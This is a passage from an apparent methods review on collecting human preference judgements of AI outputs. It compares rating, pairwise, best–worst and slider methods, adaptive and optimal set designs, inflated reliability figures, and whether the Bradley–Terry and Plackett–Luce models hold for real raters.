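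The page layout also affected the times. *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, by Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, reports that people in the same experiment who rated or compared pairs had to scroll up and down to reread the texts, while the best–worst questions fitted into a compact grid. The researchers then redesigned the rating pages, halved their length and tested them with five new people.

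The new raters took 16 minutes longer on average. They spent most of the extra time writing explanations of their decisions, which averaged 177 words each instead of 52. This increase within one method was larger than the 12-minute gap between rating and best–worst scaling in the original experiment, so a difference of about ten minutes between methods could easily come from the screen raters use rather than the method.

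In interviews, three of the five raters who compared all pairs said they found the task tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim texts they had already seen. The best–worst raters complained less about repetition and more about how hard it was to decide which text was best or worst. Popp and colleagues attribute their lighter workload to having only two criteria.

All four methods ranked GPT-4 first, mainly because even its bad answer was a proper answer. They disagreed about the other three models. The ratings and the yes-or-no answers gave the order Llama, Luminous, Mistral, while the paired comparisons gave Luminous, Llama, Mistral. The best–worst counts put Mistral second, ahead of Llama and Luminous. In the paper's text, Mistral is last under every method, but the paper's correlations between methods fit the best–worst counts.

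Each model's score combined one good text with one bad text, so the order of the models depended partly on how heavily each method penalized nonsense. The methods agreed much better about the individual texts. Popp and colleagues also say that five raters per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between models, so the rankings may differ as much because of the raters as because of the methods.

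### Lawyers and long documents

The strongest timing evidence for comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who had lawyers judge much longer texts. For each task, a lawyer received three outputs and either compared the three possible pairs or scored each output, so both methods covered the same amount of text. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median checklist score took 4.73. Yang and colleagues valued the time of most of the lawyers at $125 an hour, so a typical comparison costs $4 and a typical checklist score about $10.

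The time saved is relative to checklists of 2 to 26 criteria, depending on the task. A single rating from 1 to 5 would have taken less time than a checklist.

The comparisons also recovered the intended order of quality far better on one of the study's two measures, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for the checklists. But for each task, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' answers into one score for each of three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate), then correlated the order of those scores with the intended order. With three items and no ties, the only possible correlations are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so one reversal makes a large difference.

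The pooled comparisons ranked excellent above good on 25 of the 30 tasks and good above intermediate on 28. The pooled checklist scores did so on 16 and 18 tasks, close to the 15 expected by chance.

Pooling many weak judgements can produce a much more reliable one. The 1,530 comparisons amount to 17 for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison has a 67% chance of favouring the higher level, and they are independent, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. The 1,539 checklist scores gained little from pooling because they barely favoured the higher level individually. For a developer who can collect only one or two judgements per output, the single-judgement rates given earlier are more relevant: 66.9% for comparisons and 54.2% for checklist scores.

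The intended order is not an independent measure of quality. For each output, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to set six qualities, including precision and nuance, to the same level, but real drafts are more often strong in some respects and weak in others. The instructions may also have left stylistic traces that a reader could notice without weighing the legal analysis. Comparison had a similar advantage when GPT-5.4 judged outputs with mixed levels, but the researchers did not repeat that test with lawyers.

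Length is the most obvious of these traces. The output of higher intended quality was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a lawyer could have matched the intended order almost perfectly by always picking the longer document. The lawyers scored only 67%, so they did not simply do that. But in the length-reversal test described earlier, the share of choices favouring the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

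This makes the time saving harder to interpret. The published differences and ratios in length suggest that the three outputs for a typical task totalled roughly 4,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 16 minutes, but three comparisons at the median speed take less than six, so many of the lawyers must have skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may be quick partly because raters use shortcuts such as favouring longer outputs. In the faster half of the work, raters favoured the higher level in 64.9% of comparisons, against 70.8% in the slower half, so they may have given up some accuracy for speed.

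### Sliders as a cheaper substitute

Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, favoured marking. They wanted to rank thousands of product reviews from most negative to most positive. They used an elaborate form of best–worst scaling as their standard and looked for a method that gave similar results in less rater time.

The elaborate form, iterated best–worst scaling, sorts reviews in rounds. A worker picks the most positive and the most negative of four reviews, and these two become markers. Each later question in the round shows both markers with two new reviews, and the answers place the new reviews above, between or below the markers. The next round repeats the procedure within each of these three groups. Three rounds produce 27 ordered groups.

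Each question sorts two new reviews but shows four, so three rounds require about six readings per review, compared with one for a slider mark. With only one worker's mark per review, slider marks followed the iterated ranking more closely than marks on a seven-point scale or a blank line. When ten workers' marks were averaged, the slider had a correlation of 0.88 with the reviewers' original star ratings. The seven-point scale did just as well, but the slider was the fastest rating format.

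Han and colleagues did not report times for best–worst scaling. They argue that it takes more time because every round repeats the work, and they cite an earlier finding that it took about 4.5 times as long as assigning category labels. They do not say what was compared. If it was the time to judge one set of four items against the time to assign one label, the time per item is nearly the same.

The study shows that a method that takes little rater time can come close to one that takes much more. It did not give both methods the same number of minutes, so it can't show which is better for a fixed amount of rater time. For example, the time for three rounds of best–worst questions might have been enough for several slider marks per review, or for a single round of sets with a fitted model.

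Product reviews also suit a slider unusually well. They range from delight to fury, and people know what a one-star or five-star review sounds like. Han and colleagues had workers use the same slider on 8,000 replies, most of them written by AI systems, in short conversations. When several workers rated the same replies, their ratings correlated at only about 0.3. They did not try best–worst scaling on the replies, and it might have done no better, but the slider's success with reviews did not carry over to AI outputs.

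### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures rater effort. Best–worst scaling seems to save a lot of effort when researchers count answers, because one answer settles several pairs. The saving seems smaller when they count texts read. The only timings of complete best–worst tasks come from five people who answered an unusually large number of sets. Fewer decisions mean less work when the texts are short phrases, but with long documents most of the work is reading, so showing each document many times offsets part of the time saved.

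Whether comparison saves time depends just as much on the method it replaces. Yang and colleagues compared pairwise choices with a long checklist, which is slow and may miss what makes a document good. Han and colleagues used a slider that takes seconds. Comparison can easily be faster than the checklist but slower than the slider. The studies also define success differently, as agreement between two halves of the raters, recovery of an intended order, or closeness to another ranking, and a method can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

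The range of quality probably explains some of the rest. When some texts are excellent and others are gibberish, a five-point scale separates them quickly and comparisons add little. When all the outputs are competent, most of them may get a 4, and the rater has to compare them to find any difference. Developers of current AI systems more often have uniformly competent outputs, which is a reason to prefer comparison even though ratings took little rater time in Popp and colleagues' experiment.

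None of these studies timed best–worst scaling against pairwise comparison on the same long outputs with the same criteria. For now, the case for using best–worst scaling on long responses depends on estimates of how much raters have to read. It saves a lot of reading if raters can judge four responses after reading each one once, but none if they have to read everything twice.

A rater with eight outputs and ten minutes should choose a method based on the length of the outputs. If each takes 50 seconds to read, reading them all once takes almost seven minutes, and she would do best to rank them as she reads. A full ranking of eight provides up to 1.9 bits of information per output read, and even a rough ranking makes good use of a single reading. If the outputs are one-line slogans, she has time for a dozen or more best–worst sets.

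### Decision time as extra data

The time a rater takes can also be evidence about her preferences. People tend to choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. Two of the raters who compared all pairs for Popp and colleagues said they took longer to decide between texts in a similar style. Software can record how long each choice takes without extra work for the rater.

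The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model from cognitive psychology. In this model, evidence builds up while the rater thinks. It drifts towards the better output at a speed that depends on the difference in utility, with random jitter along the way, and she chooses when it reaches one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places the boundaries at +½ and −½. If the drift equals the difference in utility and the jitter has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance that A wins is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The model also predicts the average time:

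average time = (1 − e⁻ᵈ) / (2d(1 + e⁻ᵈ))

where *d* is the difference in utility, a − b. Now count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, and take the average. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives

average choice / average time = 2(a − b)

so the ratio rises in a straight line with the difference in utility.

Decision times could help when every judgement agrees, because the choices alone then cannot show how far apart two outputs are. Under the model, choosing between outputs whose utilities differ by 3 takes 60% as long as choosing between equals, and a difference of 5 reduces this to 39%. Ten decision times are a noisy sample, but they would still help distinguish these two cases.

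Recent work tries to make the idea less dependent on the exact model. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) estimates the ratio of average choice to average time directly. It assumes that the ratio follows a function from a family the analyst specifies, which need not come from the drift-diffusion model. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a way to fit reward models so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* argues that choices and response times together can reveal the values of a new kind of rater when choices alone cannot. Its method assumes that several raters of each kind share exactly the same values.

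All of this requires knowing how long the rater spent deciding, but software records the time between showing the outputs and receiving the answer, which includes reading, scrolling and interruptions. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records of more than 30 minutes from their timings, the longest of which lasted 54 hours. Even without interruptions, an easy choice between two long documents can take longer than a hard choice between two short ones. The method seems most promising for short outputs, or for interfaces that record when the rater has finished reading.

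## Which outputs to show together

How much an answer reveals depends partly on which outputs the rater saw together. A developer can fix all the sets before rating starts, or have a program choose each new set based on the answers received so far (adaptive design). Fixed designs are simpler and work well when there are only a few outputs.

### Balanced designs

The five sets of summaries scored earlier were balanced: every output appeared equally often, and so did every pair. For eight outputs, A to H, balance takes 14 sets of four:

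| Set | Set with the other four outputs |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| A, B, E, F | C, D, G, H |
| A, B, G, H | C, D, E, F |
| A, C, E, G | B, D, F, H |
| A, C, F, H | B, D, E, G |
| A, D, E, H | B, C, F, G |
| A, D, F, G | B, C, E, H |

Each of the seven rows shows all eight outputs once, so each output appears seven times. The 14 sets contain 84 pairs, and eight outputs form 28 different pairs, so each pair appears three times. Fewer than 14 sets of four cannot balance eight outputs. Each set pairs an output with three others, and the output must be paired equally often with all seven others, so its number of appearances has to be a multiple of seven.

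Asking about every pair once would take 28 questions instead of 14 best–worst questions. Counting repeats, raters would read 56 outputs either way, but the best–worst answers would show the order of two and a half times as many pairs.

One rater can finish all 14 sets in ten minutes only if the outputs are very short. If they are longer, several raters can divide the rows between them, and each rater will still see every output equally often. Alternatively, a single rater could answer only the first three rows. Those six sets show four pairs (A and B, C and D, E and F, G and H) three times and every other pair once.

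Complete balance is impractical in large collections. A thousand outputs form 499,500 pairs, and a set of four covers six of them, so showing every pair once would take at least 83,250 sets. Designers usually compromise by drawing sets at random while showing each output equally often. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (Lombardo, Boiardi and colleagues, 2020) recommends this for pairwise comparisons when nothing is known about the items in advance. The paper uses pairs rather than best–worst sets partly because a designer has less control over which pairs a best–worst answer ranks.

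### Connections and positions

The sets must also overlap enough for a fitted model to put all the outputs on one scale. Three sets of four are enough to connect eight outputs, but if each set overlaps only with the next, the model gives poor estimates of the distance between outputs in the first and last sets.

Suppose eight outputs are about equally good and raters make 28 pairwise comparisons. If every pair meets once, the Bradley–Terry model estimates the difference between any two utilities with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of about 1. If raters instead compare only A with B, B with C and so on up to G with H, four times each, the standard error is still about 1 for neighbours but about 2.6 for A against H, because errors accumulate over the seven links. These are large-sample approximations, but they show why a design needs many overlapping connections.

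Outputs should also appear in random positions on the screen. Suppose raters slightly prefer the left-hand output, so that it wins 60% of comparisons between equally good outputs. If system A is always on the left, the model will give it a lead of 0.4 over an equally good rival. If the program assigns the sides at random, A will win about half the time. The raters' preference still adds noise to individual answers, but it no longer favours one system. Shuffling the order of the sets similarly prevents raters' tiredness towards the end from favouring one system.

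### Asking where the answer is least predictable

In a fixed design, raters compare many pairs whose outcome is almost certain, and those answers add little information. Adaptive designs avoid such comparisons by showing raters outputs that seem close in quality.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing two outputs gives *p*(1 − *p*) of Fisher information about the difference between their utilities, where *p* is the chance that one output beats the other. This information is largest when *p* is 0.5.

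| Difference in utility | Chance that the better output wins | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |

It takes about 5.5 comparisons between outputs 3 apart to measure their difference as precisely as one comparison measures the difference between equal outputs. But under the drift-diffusion model described earlier, choosing between outputs 3 apart takes only 60% as long as choosing between equal outputs, which reduces the advantage of the close comparison to a factor of 3.3 per minute of decision time. Reading time doesn't depend on how close the outputs are, so the advantage is nearer to 5.5 when the outputs are long.

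The Swiss tournament, a format from chess, finds close opponents without a fitted model. With eight outputs it goes as follows:

1. Pair the outputs at random. Four win and four lose.
2. Pair winners with winners and losers with losers. Two outputs now have two wins, four have one and two have none.
3. Pair outputs with equal records again. One output finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none.

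This takes 12 comparisons instead of 28. It separates the top and bottom outputs but leaves two groups of three tied in the middle. One unlucky answer in the first round can also put a good output in the lower half.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted this format to preference data for reward models. Their basic version gives each output an Elo rating and pairs outputs with the closest ratings. Their preferred version, Swiss InfoGain, chooses the pairs with the highest p(1 − p) in each round and drops pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. It still favours outputs with similar ratings, but it can pair outputs from different score groups. It stops when no informative pairs are left.

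The tests used 100 simulated outputs and measured how closely each method's estimated values correlated with the true ones. In a low-budget test with about 550 comparisons, Swiss InfoGain did better than a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs. It also did better than methods that compared all 4,950 pairs, which reached a correlation of about 0.96. In a second test with varying budgets, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and the Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. The claim that Swiss InfoGain needs about 86% fewer comparisons comes from those two numbers.

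The claim that 550 comparisons can beat a full round robin needs independent confirmation. By the p(1 − p) measure, comparing all 4,950 pairs provides roughly six to eight times as much information as 550 comparisons between equally good outputs, so good pairing alone should not produce this result. The pairing formula, as printed, uses the outputs' true values, which a real developer would not know, though the description suggests that the program used running ratings instead. Using the true values would make the results too favourable, but if the program used running ratings, its advantage over the round robin remains unexplained.

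The Bradley–Terry baseline was also weak in the low-budget test. Each output appeared in only about 11 comparisons, and the fitting procedure stopped after 20 small steps. By then it had probably not fully adjusted for opponents' strength, so its scores were closer to win counts than to a proper fit.

It is also unclear how noisy the simulated raters were. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos state that rating gaps of 100, 200 and 400 points give the better output a 64%, 72% and roughly 90% chance of winning, but their printed formula gives 56%, 62% and 73%. With 10 in place of *e*, as in chess ratings, it would give 64%, 76% and 91%. Asking about close pairs is a sound idea, but the 86% figure is not reliable enough to use for planning a budget.

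### K-Sort Arena: four images at once

An earlier system, *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), combined adaptive pairing with larger sets to rank image and video generators. The researchers argued that people take in pictures much faster than text, so a voter can judge four at once. Voters could pick the best output or rank all four. After timing votes by ten trained participants, the researchers considered the extra effort for four images acceptable.

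K-Sort Arena stores two numbers for each system: an estimated score, *m*, and the uncertainty about it, *s*. After system 1 beats system 2, its new score is

m₁ + (s₁² / c) · V((m₁ − m₂) / c)

where c² is the sum of both squared uncertainties and the variances of the noise in the two judgements. V(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at *x* divided by the area to its left. If all four standard deviations are 1, a win between two systems with equal scores raises the winner's score by 0.40. A win over an opponent rated 2 points higher raises it by 0.76, and a win over one rated 2 points lower by only 0.14. The uncertainty shrinks after each result, so later votes move the score less. This is Bayesian updating, in which each answer revises an earlier estimate according to how reliable that estimate was.

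For a ranking of four outputs, the program adds up the changes from all six pairs as if they were separate comparisons. This overstates the evidence, as counting the implied pairs does in best–worst scaling, so the uncertainties will be too small.

The matchmaking starts with the system that has taken part in the fewest comparisons. Li and colleagues then aim to choose opponents of similar strength, with a bonus for those it has rarely met. But their printed formula adds the absolute difference between the scores to the bonus and selects the opponents with the highest total, so if two opponents were equally familiar, it would select the one whose score is further away. Subtracting the difference instead would make the formula match the description.

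In a simulation with 50 systems, K-Sort Arena needed 716 votes to reach the correct ranking and stay there, while Elo ratings with random pairs needed 11,692. Li and colleagues report this as a 16.3-fold gain. But each K-Sort Arena vote ranked four outputs, which gives six pairwise comparisons. The gain is 2.7-fold when measured in pairwise comparisons (4,296 against 11,692) and 8.2-fold when measured in outputs viewed.

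Li and colleagues also varied the scoring method, the set size and the matchmaking separately:

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Scoring, with pairs | Bayesian scores settled after about 1,500 votes; Elo scores were still fluctuating after 3,000 |
| Set size, with their matchmaking | Sets of four were about twice as fast as pairs; sets of six gave little further gain |
| Matchmaking, with sets of four | Their method settled soonest; random matching was still fluctuating after 3,000 votes |

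Larger sets therefore account for only about a factor of two. The remaining factor of eight comes from the scoring and the matchmaking together. Matchmaking seems to have contributed more than scoring, since with sets of four it needed at most a quarter of the votes that random matching would have needed.

Some of the gain from Bayesian scoring comes from a weakness of Elo. With a fixed step size, an Elo rating keeps moving after every vote, no matter how many came before. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at once doesn't have this problem, so it would have been a fairer comparison.

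The first scoring test also had no rater errors. Without errors, an ordinary sorting procedure can order 50 systems with at most 237 pairwise comparisons, far fewer than the 1,500 that Bayesian scoring took. In a test closer to what human raters do, the researchers made 5% of the answers contradict the true order, and Bayesian scoring took about 2,000 votes.

### Optimal plans computed in advance

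When outputs share measurable features, a developer can also look for informative sets before raters make any choices. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes each answer to a question by a list of numbers and assumes that the answer's utility is a weighted sum of them. The developer selects the questions on which raters' choices would give the most information about the weights, then uses those choices to estimate the weights and predict the utilities of answers that no one has judged.

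Suppose there are 100 questions, each with two answers. For 99 of them, the answers differ only in length, and for the last, they differ only in accuracy, by an equally large amount. If a program picks questions at random, 99% of the ratings will be about length. Mukherjee and colleagues' plan would devote half the ratings to the accuracy question, because otherwise the weight on accuracy would remain uncertain.

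The plan gives each set of outputs a probability of being shown. For every pair in a set, the program takes the difference between the two lists of features. It combines these differences into a matrix and chooses the probabilities that make the determinant of the matrix as large as possible. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Statisticians call the resulting plan a D-optimal design. If the outputs share no features and each has its own utility, the D-optimal plan treats all pairs alike, as a balanced design does.

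Mukherjee and colleagues tested the plan on two collections of AI responses, using simulated rankings based on the real preferences in the data. On 2,000 questions with five answers each, from the public dataset Nectar, the plan needed 150 rankings to match the best alternative with 500. On 2,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, it needed 300 judgements, while the closest alternatives, including random selection, needed 1,000. The researchers also tried a more adaptive version and found no benefit for pairs.

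Their method chooses among lists that already exist. Choosing which outputs to put together is a larger problem, because 100 outputs can form 161,700 sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that makes this manageable by searching only a sample of the sets. The program starts with a plan that assigns probabilities to sets. At each step, it draws up to 100,000 possible sets at random, finds the one that would add the most information, and moves some probability to it. The final plan contains a small number of sets to show raters.

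They tested it on lists of 100 passages that answer a search query, using simulated rankings and rankings already in the data. The sets it chose produced more accurate rankings than randomly chosen sets. Planning for sets of three took 27 minutes of computing, though about three minutes would have given similar results. They treated the existing rankings as free of noise and counted questions rather than rater time.

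Both studies assume that raters rank the whole set. Mukherjee and colleagues expect the approach to extend to any type of answer whose probability a model can calculate, which would include best–worst answers. The benefit also depends on the features. If accuracy matters to raters but the features don't capture it, the program can't select pairs for their difference in accuracy.

### Simulated raters and real ones

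Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated raters who share one true utility for each output. Real raters may disagree, so a *p* near 0.5 can mean that the group is divided rather than that the two outputs are equal. An adaptive program may then keep showing a pair that more answers won't settle. Fixed balanced designs are less exposed to this problem because they don't favor pairs with close results.

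Adaptive rounds also make raters wait. A Swiss tournament can't pair outputs for its second round until the first is complete, so one slow rater may hold up everyone else. A program that updates after every answer avoids the wait, but it relies most on whoever answers fastest.

Lombardo and colleagues propose a compromise with between two and ten rounds. All raters judge random pairs in the first round, and later rounds include only the items with the highest scores so far. Within a round, raters can work at the same time. With five rounds and half the items dropped after each of the first four, the remaining sixteenth of the items get about 2.6 times as many comparisons as they would if the same total were spread evenly. This suits a developer who mainly wants to find the best outputs. The scores need adjusting between rounds because later rounds compare items with stronger ones. With D-optimal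 plans, raters never have to wait, because the program computes the plans before any rater starts.

### Inflated reliability

Adaptive selection can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Researchers found this in school assessment, where examiners compare pupils' essays instead of marking them. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

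Studies of this kind usually report scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, the reliability is 0.80. If chance raises the variance to 8 while the calculated error stays the same, the reliability rises to 0.90, although the ranking is no better.

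Adaptive pairing can spread the scores in this way. Suppose all the essays are equally good. Half of them win their first comparisons by luck, and the program then mostly pairs early winners with each other and early losers with each other. An essay that wins half its later comparisons against early winners gets a higher score than one that wins half against early losers. Few later comparisons cross between the groups, so little can correct the gap that luck created, whereas random pairing would keep comparing essays across the groups. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found in simulations that adaptive selection could produce a reliability above 0.8 from completely random answers.

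The same thing happened with real examiners. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, compared adaptive with random pairing on English essays from an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, the study used 150 essays of about 500 words and a separate group of examiners for each method.

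The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97. To check this, Vitello and Bramley used a subset of the essays in which every essay was compared with every other, and found a reliability of 0.82. Random pairing gave 0.70. Vitello and Bramley later revised these two lower figures to 0.84 and 0.72.

Even the corrected figure is higher for adaptive pairing, so it may have helped. But the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays by the same pupils. The study shows that the 0.97 was too high, but it can't show which method is more accurate because each group had different examiners.

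Assessors use reliability figures to decide how many comparisons they need, so inflated figures can also lead a developer to stop collecting comparisons too early. Hamilton and Tawn report that Digital Assess, a company that runs such assessments, made its pairing less adaptive because of these concerns. No More Marking, the largest platform of this kind, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

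Developers who rank AI outputs adaptively face the same risk. They can check their scores by leaving some comparisons between randomly chosen outputs out of the fit and seeing how often the scores predict the winner. With 100 such comparisons, the standard error of the success rate is at most 5 percentage points. Splitting one adaptive collection into random halves doesn't solve the problem, because answers in each half helped to choose the questions in the other.

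## Does one rater judge by one stable scale?

Even a well-designed set of questions gives a poor ranking if the rater doesn't choose in the way that the scoring method assumes. For a single rater, the assumptions amount to five premises:

1. She has a preference about the outputs in front of her.
2. Her preferences are transitive. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.
3. How she chooses between two outputs does not depend on what else is in the set.
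4. Her best and worst picks draw on the same utilities, read from opposite ends.
5. Those utilities stay the same throughout the session.

If all five premises are true, one number per output explains everything she does except the noise. But noise makes the premises hard to test, because a rater sometimes contradicts herself under any of these models, so one odd answer doesn't refute them. A fair test compares the number of times she contradicts herself with the number expected from noise alone.

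### Preferences that go round in a circle

A rater who guesses on all three pairs among three outputs will produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) a quarter of the time. Cycles remain fairly common even when she has clear preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they occur in 13% of cases with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and in 3% with utilities of 4, 2 and 0. The model makes the two directions of a cycle equally likely, whatever the utilities, so noise does not explain a rater who repeatedly produces a cycle in the same direction among the same three outputs.

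She can do this for sensible reasons. Suppose three outputs rank as follows on three criteria:

| Output | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose a rater compares outputs on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever output wins on at least two of the three. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and warmth, and C beats A on brevity and warmth. These preferences form a cycle, so no three utilities can reproduce them. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, even though she always makes the same choice.

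A best–worst question about all three outputs can't reveal the cycle, because each of the six possible answers gives a consistent order. If the rater thinks of accuracy first, she may pick A as best and C as worst. That answer implies that A beats C, although she would choose C if she saw only those two. Asking about the three pairs separately takes more questions, but it lets her answers form a cycle and so contradict the model. Some of the consistency of best–worst data therefore comes from the form of the question.

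Repeating the best–worst question may reveal the cycle. Suppose the rater uses a single criterion each time, and uses accuracy, brevity and warmth equally often. She ranks the outputs A, B, C for accuracy; C, A, B for brevity; and B, C, A for warmth. Every answer is transitive, but in the implied pairs A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Tabulating the pairs shows this cycle, but the best-minus-worst scores don't, because they are zero for all three outputs.

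Differences too small to notice can also cause cycles. Suppose A is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than B, and B is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than C. The rater can't detect these differences in accuracy, so she picks the shorter output each time, choosing B over A and C over B. The difference in accuracy between A and C is large enough to notice, so she chooses A over C.

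*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical treatment of training on preferences, lists cycles among the ways people depart from the Bradley–Terry model. It explains cycles as the result of different attributes deciding different comparisons, but this doesn't show how often they occur. Ordinary training data seldom shows this either, because one rater rarely judges all three pairs among the same three outputs.

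Defenders of the model can reply that cycles among outputs of nearly equal quality matter little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a method for preparing reward-model data, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are partly cyclic. It lists near ties, subjective tasks with several good answers and conflicts between groups of raters as common sources of cycles. Its developers direct more labelling effort to these cases, and correct or down-weight choices that form cycles and contradict a reference reward model. This is reasonable when noise causes the cycle, but in the three-criteria example it would change a choice that the rater makes every time.

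A better defence is that many raters may not count the criteria on which each output wins. If a rater forms an overall impression by adding up how good each output is on accuracy, brevity and warmth, her preferences can't form a cycle, because each output gets a single total. A cycle can arise only if she compares outputs one criterion at a time, which seems more likely with two short outputs side by side than with two long ones that she reads in turn.

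### Near-copies in the same set

Suppose a rater picks A and B equally often, perhaps because A is brief, B is detailed, and she wants detail about half the time. The developer then adds B′, which is B with one adjective replaced by a synonym. If all three outputs have equal utility, the Plackett–Luce model predicts that she will pick each as best a third of the time. But B′ gives her no new reason to reject A, so she will still pick A 50% of the time and B and B′ 25% each. An analyst who fits the model to these picks will estimate A's utility as 0.69 higher than B's, although the rater has no preference between them.

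*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example with "dog", "cat" and "feline" as three guesses at a person's favourite pet. IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives, the technical name for Luce's axiom. The axiom fails here because whatever makes the rater favour B on a given occasion also makes her favour B′. Thurstone's formula allows for this shared noise through the correlation *r*, but the Plackett–Luce model assumes the noise on each output is independent.

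Developers often create near-copies unintentionally when they draw several responses to one prompt from the same model, because most of those samples may make the same points in slightly different words. A set of four could easily contain three versions of the model's usual answer and one unusual answer. A rater who prefers the usual answer must then choose among its three versions for the best pick.

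Xu and colleagues tested this with simulated raters. They asked whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the answers, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether the set held one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. If the rate for pairs is 70%, Luce's rule predicts 88% for the sets of four. Much of this gap comes from the instructions, which built in two kinds of rater, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is for people.

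Showing only pairs avoids most of the difficulty, since two copies of an output can't split the votes against a third. Best–worst questions also help. Suppose a set contains A, B and B′, a copy of B, and the rater prefers B to A 60% of the time. In those cases she picks one of the copies as best and A as worst. The other 40% of the time, she picks A as best and one of the copies as worst.

| Output | Best | Worst | Score |
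|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | −0.20 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 0.10 |
| B′ | 30% | 20% | 0.10 |

Counting only best picks puts A first, which is the wrong order. The best-minus-worst score puts the copies first, because they share the worst picks as well as the best ones. The distances are still unreliable, and the score corrects the order only if the rater keeps the copies together at one end of her ranking, as she would if she could hardly tell them apart.

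Rankings from pairwise comparisons can also depend on which outputs are included. If we add a near-copy of C to the example of the rater with three criteria, A beats B but loses to both copies of C, for an average win rate of 1/3. B loses to A but beats both copies, for 2/3. Each copy of C beats A, loses to B and ties with the other copy, for 1/2. When every pair counts equally, a regularised Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their average win rates, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. The three-way tie therefore becomes B, C, A, although the rater's preferences haven't changed.

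Their solution is to give less weight to outputs that resemble others in the collection. If each copy of C counts half, all three win rates return to 1/2. A simpler precaution is to remove near-duplicates before assembling the sets. The developer then has to decide how similar two outputs must be to count as duplicates, and even a one-word difference, such as an added "not", can reverse an output's meaning.

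### Are worst picks the reverse of best picks?

A rater may choose the best output for its overall quality but the worst for one serious fault, such as an invented quotation. She could then pick an excellent response with an invented quotation as the best on one occasion and the worst on another.

The usual single-scale models predict that a rater who often picks an output as best will seldom pick it as worst. Suppose she picks one output of a set of four as best 40% of the time, and the other three are equally good. By Luce's rule, that output has twice the strength of each of the others. With the signs of the utilities reversed, the same rule gives a 14% chance that she picks it as worst. If she actually picks it as worst 40% of the time, either she uses different criteria for the two picks or her impression of this output varies far more than her impressions of the others.

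*The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable* (Hawkins, Marley and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people use the same scale to choose the best and worst options. Participants judged areas in one experiment and mobile phones in another. They chose the best option, the worst option or both, and the type of question did not change the preferences they expressed. Options often chosen as best were seldom chosen as worst, both within and between participants. A model of choices and response times also fit the data well when its values for worst choices were the inverse of those for best choices.

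This is good evidence for a single scale in simple choices. The area experiment was an easy test because area has only one dimension. Choosing a phone is more like judging AI outputs, since a buyer has to trade one feature against another. But neither task resembles reading four long responses, where a single sentence can spoil an otherwise excellent response.

Developers can run the same test on their own data by fitting one set of utilities to the best picks and another to the worst picks. If the premise holds, the second set should be roughly the first with its signs reversed. An output that breaks this pattern is worth checking, because it probably has both an obvious strength and an obvious fault.

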